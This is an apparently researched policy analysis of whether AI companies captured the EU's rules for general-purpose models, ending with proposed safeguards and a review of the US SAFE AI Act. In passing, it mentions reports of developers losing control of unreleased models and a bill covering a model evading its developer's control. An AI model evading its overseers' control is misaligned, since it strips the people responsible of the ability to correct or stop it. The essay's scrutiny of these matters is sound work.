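Industrial policy can still become capture. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that companies deliberately cultivated the belief that their interests and the country's were the same, and that the resulting policy harmed the public. It is plausible that Mistral and Aleph Alpha cultivated this belief, since both presented themselves as European alternatives to the American companies. But they may have been right that Europe needed such alternatives, so public harm would have to be shown separately.

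### Two studies of capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. Four were with people at European think tanks, three in the EU and one in the UK. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

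| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steering research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information about models | 9 |
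| Status | Deference to executives and technical insiders | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |

The experts' examples of agenda-setting included warnings about a race with China and the argument that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than general-purpose systems. France, Germany and Italy used the second argument in November 2023. Two experts independently mentioned O's work for Mistral. One European expert said that industry had tried to widen the open-source exemption and raise the computing threshold. Raising the threshold would have helped the largest developers, but it fell in the last days of the talks.

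Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about corporate influence. They also named 14 different goals for regulating AI, from preventing harm to legal certainty, which suggests that it is hard to agree on the public interest. The sample was small and not random, and giving the experts a list probably prompted some of their answers. Agenda-setting's high score means that the experts think companies use it a lot, but the interviews were not designed to measure whether it works.

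Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news articles. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups. Pairs of researchers then labelled 100 articles and recorded 249 instances. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods, one of which covered the AI Act trilogues. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained no mechanism.

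The results depended heavily on how the team chose articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers chose themselves but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. For moves between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The combined total is therefore not a sound measure of how common capture is. The low Reuters figure for lobbying isn't a good estimate either, because Reuters may miss lobbying that happens in private.

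The labels were also hard to apply. On the first pass, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on final labels, dropping any they could not agree on. For example, one researcher had labelled a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of a government. The team dropped that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

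A larger problem is that many of the 27 mechanisms could occur without changing any regulation. They include exaggerating what a technology can do, sponsoring events and disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks copyright law may do great harm without capturing the copyright regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms have. Yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture", which goes further than a count of news reports can support.

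Their brief account of the EU is also too sweeping. They write that each stage of drafting diluted the Code of Practice until human rights protections became optional. The claim about optional protections is largely right for discrimination. But the final Code was firmer on pirate websites than the first draft, and it kept a requirement for outside evaluators that the Act itself lacks.

### Testing the December 2023 deal

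#### The public interest

Neither the Parliament's mandate nor the final Act is a good standard for the public interest, although both passed by large majorities. The mandate is the most obvious candidate because directly elected members adopted it, but using it would count every later concession as a step away from the public interest, including those that corrected mistakes. Using the final Act would make capture impossible by definition.

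It is more useful to judge the rules by their purpose. Developers of the models most capable of large-scale harm should have to look for that harm and reduce it, and someone independent should be able to check their work. Smaller developers should not face costs out of proportion to the danger. Evidence could show this standard to be wrong. For example, if outside testers never found anything that developers had missed, there would be no case for independent checks.

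The first condition is therefore met, although the standard is contestable. It also has to rest on what people could know at the time. Kwak warns that a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, so the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 can't settle whether negotiators betrayed the public in 2023.

#### The shift

By this standard the record is mixed. Limiting the heaviest duties to the largest models moved the text towards what several companies wanted, but it also removed costs from small developers, which the mandate had treated the same as OpenAI. Negotiators kept binding risk assessment for the upper tier, added incident reporting and lowered the computing threshold.

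The loss of regular outside testing is the clearest shift away from the public interest. Comparing the final rules with the Spanish presidency's October plan shows this shift, but it is smaller when they are compared with the Parliament's mandate. The evidence does not prove that the chapter as a whole shifted in that direction.

#### Intent, action and cause

The evidence establishes industry's intent. Google and Microsoft objected in writing to compulsory outside testing, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha openly opposed rules for models. The two start-ups probably hardened the French and German positions, but those governments then lost the argument over binding duties. Industry's role in removing the outside testing requirement is unproven, because no public draft from the five weeks in which it disappeared shows who removed it.

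The December 2023 deal therefore does not meet the test for regulatory capture. It is also only one deal, and Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

### Testing the later stages

The public interest is easier to state for the Code of Practice, because the Act already contained a standard. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. If the Code required less of developers than the Act intended, that would be the kind of weakening Carpenter and Moss call corrosive.

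The Code's change to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk comes closest to regulatory capture. The change probably departed from the Act's intention, but this isn't proven, because the chairs had a respectable legal reason for it. The request from Google and Microsoft probably contributed, since the next draft granted it.

The evidence on purchased datasets is weaker at the most important step, because no public document connects the companies to the final deletion of the copyright checks. The chairs also dropped performance indicators, and the public record does not even show which companies asked for that.

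In 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, as European companies had requested. Whether the delay harmed the public depends on whether the rules would have worked while technical standards and national authorities were still missing. Their absence might have forced a delay anyway.

| Change | Shift away from the public interest | Industry sought it | Industry caused an appreciable part |
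|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing left out of the Act | Shown against the October plan | Shown | Unproven |
| French and German opposition to binding model rules | Likely, but the final deal mostly reversed it | Shown | Likely |
| Discrimination made optional in the Code | Likely | Shown | Likely |
| Checks on purchased datasets left out of the Code | Likely | Shown | Unproven |
| Performance indicators left out of the Code | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
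| High-risk rules delayed | Unproven | Shown | Unproven |
| Model developers' duties delayed | Did not happen | Shown | Did not happen |

### The case for calling it capture

Each of these changes has an innocent explanation, but so many innocent explanations in a row are harder to accept. Companies that lost an argument in one forum could continue it in the next, where fewer outsiders were watching. The Act left much of the detail on risk assessment to a voluntary code, as Google had asked, and developers then had their own workshops with the chairs who drafted the code. This sequence would favour the companies that could afford to attend every stage, even if nobody had planned it.

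The strict test also requires people who allege capture to provide evidence they can't obtain. No public record exists of the technical meetings in 2023, and participants in the Code say they never received the minutes of the developers' workshops. If missing records always count in industry's favour, secrecy protects captured rules from criticism. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases because they think false accusations are the more common error.

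This is a good reason to be suspicious and demand the records, but a weaker reason to reach a verdict without them. The missing records could instead show that a government acted for its own reasons, or that an official found the drafting unworkable.

### The case against

If companies had controlled the process, they would have won better terms. The largest developers became subject to binding duties, a lower threshold than in the presidency's draft, and a higher maximum fine than in the Parliament's. Those that signed the Code also accepted outside evaluation, with exceptions. European companies failed to get the duties on models postponed, even when the Commission was ready to postpone other parts of the Act.

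So far, the AI Office has not behaved like a captured regulator. It demanded information from developers within weeks of gaining its powers, and pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more when their first answers fell short. These are early steps, and a regulator can question companies for years without imposing a fine. But these demands are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency sees its job as protecting the industry.

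Developers, publishers and companies building on other firms' models also had conflicting interests, so there was no single industry that could have captured the rule-making. A few companies could still have captured it at the expense of the rest, but showing that would require evidence about those companies specifically, which a count of everyone's lobbying meetings doesn't provide.

### Whether strict rules would have helped the largest companies

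Mensch's version of the capture argument follows Stigler. Compliance has fixed costs, and a large company can spread them over more sales. Suppose Article 28b had cost every developer €5 million a year. That is 0.005 per cent of turnover for a company with sales of €100 billion, but 25 per cent for a start-up with sales of €20 million. Although the rule would apply equally to both, it might drive only the start-up out of business.

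This can happen even when a rule protects people. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug regulation, where established firms can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman made the same point about the bank safety rules of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close. Neither example means that the public would be better off with untested drugs or fragile banks.

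Dickinson (2026) takes the argument further in *Law Proofing the Future*, expecting companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Large technology companies are well organised and have much at stake, while the burden of a bad rule is spread thinly across everyone else. Dickinson therefore prefers general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, to a special AI rulebook that companies could capture. But liability usually begins after someone has suffered harm and can identify who caused it, so it offers little protection against a danger such as a biological weapon.

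The companies' demands mostly contradict the idea that they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Microsoft and Google asked negotiators to focus on the most capable models, which were their own and their closest rivals'. A company trying to keep out start-ups would have defended the Parliament's single tier. One exception is Google's argument in October that smaller, openly released models could also be risky, since rules based on it could have burdened Google's open-source competitors.

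The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak rules than excessive ones. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) supports this with economic theory. The most capable models cost a lot to train and little to run, so the market tends towards one or a few producers even without regulation.

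Vipra and Korinek worry that such concentration could increase regulatory capture. They also see a possible advantage, because a developer with fewer competitors has less reason to rush out an unsafe model. They recommend safety and quality standards for the leading producers alongside measures to keep the market open. Their paper was published by Brookings, a research institution that receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but the paper proposes regulating those companies somewhat like public utilities, which the companies were not seeking.

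Incumbents still have a subtler advantage. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this would spare them new spending while forcing competitors to reach the same level. The Code's safety chapter partly fits that description, since its drafters drew on existing company practice.

However, the same commitments can also protect the public. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped seeking changes to a cotton dust rule once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might equally have lasted because of political inertia or public support. An AI developer's acceptance of a safety duty could have any of these explanations.

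The barrier argument is weaker still because a start-up below the computing threshold of 10^25 operations doesn't have to meet the AI Act's heaviest duties. The argument will matter more if training becomes cheap enough for small companies to cross the threshold and the Commission leaves it unchanged.

### The verdict

Judging by the evidence now public, the December 2023 deal was not regulatory capture. Companies tried to weaken the rules and probably influenced two governments, but the final text kept binding duties that those governments had opposed. "Industry influence" is the accurate term, because "capture" would also imply that the companies turned the chapter as a whole against the public interest, which nobody has shown.

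The Code's treatment of discrimination is the best candidate for weak, corrosive capture, because all three conditions are at least likely to be met. But it is only one provision, and the chairs might have reached it through their own legal reasoning even if the companies had not asked for it. The evidence does not establish persistent capture of the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

Strong capture is unlikely. It would mean that the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rules, but even the weakened versions make the largest developers assess dangers that no earlier EU law specifically required them to assess. Nobody has measured the benefits and costs well enough to settle the matter with the formula.

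New evidence could change this verdict. A November 2023 draft that replaced outside testing with a company's distinctive wording would greatly strengthen the case against the December deal. So would minutes showing that the Code's chairs first rejected the change on discrimination, then accepted it after Google and Microsoft threatened not to sign. The AI Office's conduct will matter too, particularly if it routinely accepts developers' claims that they could not find a qualified outside evaluator.

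## Reducing the risk when frontier models are regulated

The public record doesn't prove that companies captured the EU's rules for general-purpose models, partly because outsiders can't see who changed the text. This problem will keep coming up with rules for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Safeguards can limit industry's influence, or at least leave enough evidence for others to detect it.

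### Why frontier oversight is exposed

According to the Commission, only a handful of companies are developing models with systemic risk. One firm's refusal to cooperate matters little to a regulator of thousands, but Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice left an obvious gap in the Code's coverage. A small group can also coordinate easily, as Google and Microsoft may have done when they used identical words about discrimination. However, journalists can watch a small group more closely.

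These companies also hold most of the relevant knowledge. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who compared the AI Act, the Code and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. They argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules, because they help define risk assessment while supplying the computing power and expertise that AI depends on. The study interprets policy documents and doesn't measure how often the companies got the rules they wanted. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

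Regulators rely heavily on developers' own tests. The AI Act lets a company's employees carry out the adversarial testing it requires, although a bad result could delay the company's product. Hiring outside evaluators only partly removes this conflict of interest. Anthropic circulated a draft US bill in 2026 that would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator might still worry that an unfavourable one would lose them the next contract.

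Voluntary codes and technical standards give companies further chances to shape their duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the discretion the Act leaves to developers, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati work at The Future Society, which campaigns for strict enforcement. Model developers can rely on the Code only until European technical standards are ready, so a company that lost an argument over the Code can raise it again when experts write those standards.

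Finally, governments want national champions. There are so few frontier developers that a government may have only one to protect, and it can easily mistake that company's interests for the country's. The rules may also long outlast the companies they were meant to help. Germany defended Aleph Alpha as a future rival to OpenAI, but within two years the company had moved away from developing frontier models.

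### Publishing drafts during negotiations

Outside testing disappeared from the AI Act drafts between 17 October and 28 November 2023. If the institutions had published each version of the four-column document, readers could have dated the change more precisely. If they had also recorded which institution proposed it, readers would have known whose role to examine. Readers still could not have identified a company from these records, but researchers could have compared the new wording with lobbying papers such as Meta's 134-page table.

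EU law favours openness more than the institutions' practice does. In 2018 the General Court ruled that trilogue tables are not secret by default, but this came too late to help anyone follow the talks in question. The Parliament had released the disputed columns in 2016, after those negotiations ended (General Court of the EU, *The European Parliament must in principle grant access*, 2018). The court extended the same reasoning to Council working groups in a case on company accounts (General Court of the EU, *The Council must grant access to documents*, 2023).

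A third case shows the limits of going to court. El Harch, in *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, explains that Emilio De Capitani, a former secretary of the Parliament's civil liberties committee, asked for 33 Council working papers in March 2023, and the Council withheld three. The court annulled that refusal in October 2025, more than two and a half years after the request. It also held that De Capitani could not use this kind of lawsuit to make the Council publish documents in its register, so people who want to follow a negotiation must keep requesting them.

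In July 2023, Vranken asked for the latest AI Act table on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory (*Trilogue AI Act*, 2023). The Parliament referred him to a version dated 23 June, which predated the July trilogue. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had told the Council in 2021 that the public should see all four columns of such tables during negotiations, according to a decision by the European Ombudsman. The Council nevertheless marked its note on the AI Act, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023), as restricted.

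The Digital Omnibus on AI followed the same pattern. In June 2026 De Capitani (2026) asked for the tables from the trilogues of 28 April and 6 May, his 27th request for trilogue documents since March 2023. The Parliament extended its deadline on 6 July and released the tables only after that. By then it had approved the law, and the Council had given final approval on 29 June. Insiders had access sooner, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reports on a table dated 15 April that its journalists had seen.

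Publishing these documents would take little extra work, since the institutions' staff already produce them. The main drawback is that negotiators would have less room to make tentative offers.

Publicity can change a proposal, as Anthropic's draft bill shows. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety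 bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the bill.

Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had openly advocated since June. The leak may have mattered because it gave critics exact wording to object to. However, a promise to revise a draft doesn't guarantee that the new version will be stricter, and a company worried about its reputation may react differently from governments in a trilogue.

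### Recording meetings and lobbying papers

A register covering the Council and national ministries would have shown which companies met French, German and Italian officials in autumn 2023, and when, but not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Written submissions are more useful for judging influence, because researchers can look for their arguments and wording in later drafts.

The European Ombudsman examined requests for access to legislative papers on three laws, including the Digital Markets Act. The Commission often refused to release technology companies' submissions on that law, citing the companies' commercial interests. In some cases it argued that the submissions contained the companies' "views" and "positions", as lobbying papers normally do. The Ombudsman said the exception for commercial interests should cover only genuinely sensitive intellectual property, business secrets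 or financial information.

The inquiry also found that the Commission missed the legal deadline for about half of the requests. Three replies were roughly 60, 90 and 120 working days late. When an NGO requested documents about the AI Act, the Commission withheld all or part of four out of 14, and the NGO complained in February 2024. According to the European Ombudsman (2024), the case was settled that November, three months after the Act entered into force.

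A better rule would make officials publish, within two weeks, the date, participants and subject of each meeting with a lobbyist, along with any paper the lobbyist gave them. This would take staff time, and some companies might share less information. National governments would also have to accept the rule for their own ministries, which is probably the biggest obstacle.

This case provides little evidence that registers reduce influence, but they do help people investigate it. The known list of Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers gave researchers somewhere to start. The main weakness of registers is incomplete coverage. The Parliament's rules, for example, cover only scheduled meetings, not a lobbyist's phone call to an assistant.

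### Cooling-off rules for former ministers

France restricted lobbying by its former minister Cédric O, but he could still argue Mistral's case in public and sit on a government advisory committee. Barring former ministers from paid work for companies in their field, and from joining such committees, would have closed that channel to him. The ban might not have changed the French position, because Mistral's chief executive sat on the same committee.

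Someone also has to check that former officials follow the rules. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reports on an inquiry into moves from 15 EU agencies to the private sector. Only four checked whether former staff followed their restrictions, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (2026). Seven had rules on conflicts arising from what board members did after leaving. The inquiry did not cover national ministers, so it is only indirect evidence about cases like O's.

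Long bans on working in industry after a public job are a particular problem in this field. The people best able to test frontier models often come from the companies that build them, and may refuse a public job that would keep them out of the industry for years. It would make sense to have longer bans for ministers and shorter ones for technical staff, with a rule that staff cannot work on their former employer's models.

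### Public technical expertise

With a strong testing team of its own in 2023, the EU could have checked Google's claim that qualified outside testers were scarce, or offered to do some of the testing itself. It might still have dropped the requirement, but it would have relied less on the developers' account of what was practical.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies that The Future Society expected in the upper tier. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive investment, which governments struggle to provide. Wei and colleagues recommend building such expertise in government and civil society. Their advice is informed opinion drawn from expert interviews, and it does not prove that better-staffed regulators resist industry influence. Staff hired from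 AI companies could also bring the industry's assumptions with them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they all find competent ones, Google's argument that a shortage of auditors justifies leaving outside testing out of a law will be less convincing.

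### Funding for outside groups

Public comments on proposed rules give some idea of what outside groups can contribute. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments sent to US federal agencies in response to 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations that human readers had marked in a sample, depending on the citation type.

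The table compares comments of equal length. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations as in a comment from a business.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses therefore did not overwhelm regulators with research in these comments, contrary to what the theory of information capture might suggest. They may still have an information advantage, because a company's most valuable evidence may be unpublished test results, which it can describe without citing anything or discuss in a private meeting. The business category also includes many companies that don't develop frontier models.

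Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of sources. That seems too generous, since a group can cite widely and still select only the evidence that suits it. The study did not record which policies the comments supported. It found that 38 commenters, 5 per cent of the total, accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

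The study also doesn't show whether the research changed any rules. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's work on 854 US federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Funding more submissions may therefore achieve little if regulators don't have to explain how they used them.

In 2023, more funding could have helped European groups answer Google's October paper in detail and send people to several capitals. It would have helped less with drafts they couldn't see. Funding could also compromise their independence, because a group may hesitate to criticise a ministry it depends on for money. An independent body could reduce this risk by awarding grants for several years at a time, and the groups should disclose all their funders.

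### Fixed duties in law

If the AI Act had explicitly required every developer in the upper tier to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, the Code's drafters could not have made that assessment optional. A requirement in the Act for outside testing would also have applied to companies that refused to sign the Code. Putting these requirements in the Act is the safeguard most likely to have changed the rules themselves, but only if supporters could have got them through the trilogues.

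Leaving details until later does not always weaken the rules, and fixed duties can become outdated. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote the Act before AI agents came into widespread use. They also find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. The Code also restored some of the outside assessment that negotiators had dropped from the Act.

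Changing a law is also slow and can expose it to new lobbying. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though its negotiators faced a firm deadline.

It therefore makes sense for the law to settle who must test a model, which dangers the tests must cover, who checks the results and when the duties begin. A public agency can then update the testing methods. This is compatible with the groups' letter to the Senate, in which they asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies. The agency should publish its drafts and explain major changes, because otherwise companies could move their private lobbying to the agency.

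### The objection that bargaining will move elsewhere

Greenwood, Brandsma and colleagues (2020), in *Trilogue reform*, report that EU institutions oppose more openness because they think it would push discussions into even more informal settings. If negotiators knew the public would soon read the fourth column, they could settle the difficult points by telephone and write down only the result, so the published table would look complete but reveal very little.

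The risk is plausible, but much of the bargaining already happens informally, during breaks and in bilateral contacts. De Capitani, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU Council must grant access on request to documents*, replied by asking whether the best way to protect a decision is to hide negotiations to which "only the lobbies have access". Greenwood and colleagues note that lobbyists also want more transparency, even though they often learn what is happening through their networks.

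The institutions have also offered little evidence that publication would cause harm. In the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Council cited the need to protect ongoing decisions in 32 cases, usually with general warnings about outside pressure or the difficulty of reaching agreement. The Ombudsman told the Council that its reasons for refusing were not concrete enough (Anjinho, 2025). The Omnibus negotiators still reached a deal after journalists had seen their table, but one case isn't enough to establish the effects of routine publication.

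The objection is a good reason to let negotiators keep tentative offers private for a short time. But publishing the table only after each political trilogue would have missed the crucial period in 2023, because six weeks passed between the fourth and fifth meetings. Publishing a new version every two weeks would have given the public two more drafts before 28 November. In 2016, the Ombudsman recommended a less ambitious reform, a joint database meant mainly for use after negotiations. The institutions began discussing it then but had produced nothing concrete by 2020, according to Greenwood and colleagues.

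### Applying the checklist to the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is a US proposal to regulate frontier models. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The table draws on *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) and the account by Hashim and colleagues.

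| Question | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders read drafts before lawmakers decide? | Yes, so far |
| Can they see who asked for changes? | The announcement names nobody whom the sponsors consulted |
| Does someone independent check the companies' tests? | Yes, including government evaluators inside the companies |
| Will the regulator have enough expertise? | It creates a regulator in the Commerce Department; the announcement gives no budget or staff numbers |
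| Are there limits on moves between government and industry? | The announcement mentions none |
| Do outside groups have the means to take part? | The sponsors invite feedback, but the announcement mentions no funding |
| Does the law fix the main duties? | It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations |
| Can another authority act if this one is too lenient? | Yes, states can adopt stronger protections |

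The proposal does well on early publication and outside checks. Researchers can compare the outline with the discussion draft and later amendments, which was much harder with the AI Act. Using government evaluators would also avoid the conflict of interest in Anthropic's draft, which would let companies pay their own evaluators. Working inside a company for years could still make evaluators sympathetic to it, so the regulator should rotate them and have its own experts review their findings.

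The requirement for safety frameworks needs the closest attention. If companies can decide which dangers count and how much risk is acceptable, they will largely determine what the law requires of them. The final bill should set minimum requirements for the frameworks and let the regulator reject inadequate ones.

Hashim and colleagues describe one rival bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. That gives the regulator more power but also gives companies a reason to lobby over every decision. The other rival bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, so more would depend on what happens after Congress passes it.

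Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. During that time, the new regulator would have to hire staff and work out how to apply the law, while companies would have strong reasons to seek meetings with it. The regulator should therefore start its register of meetings and lobbying papers on the day it opens.
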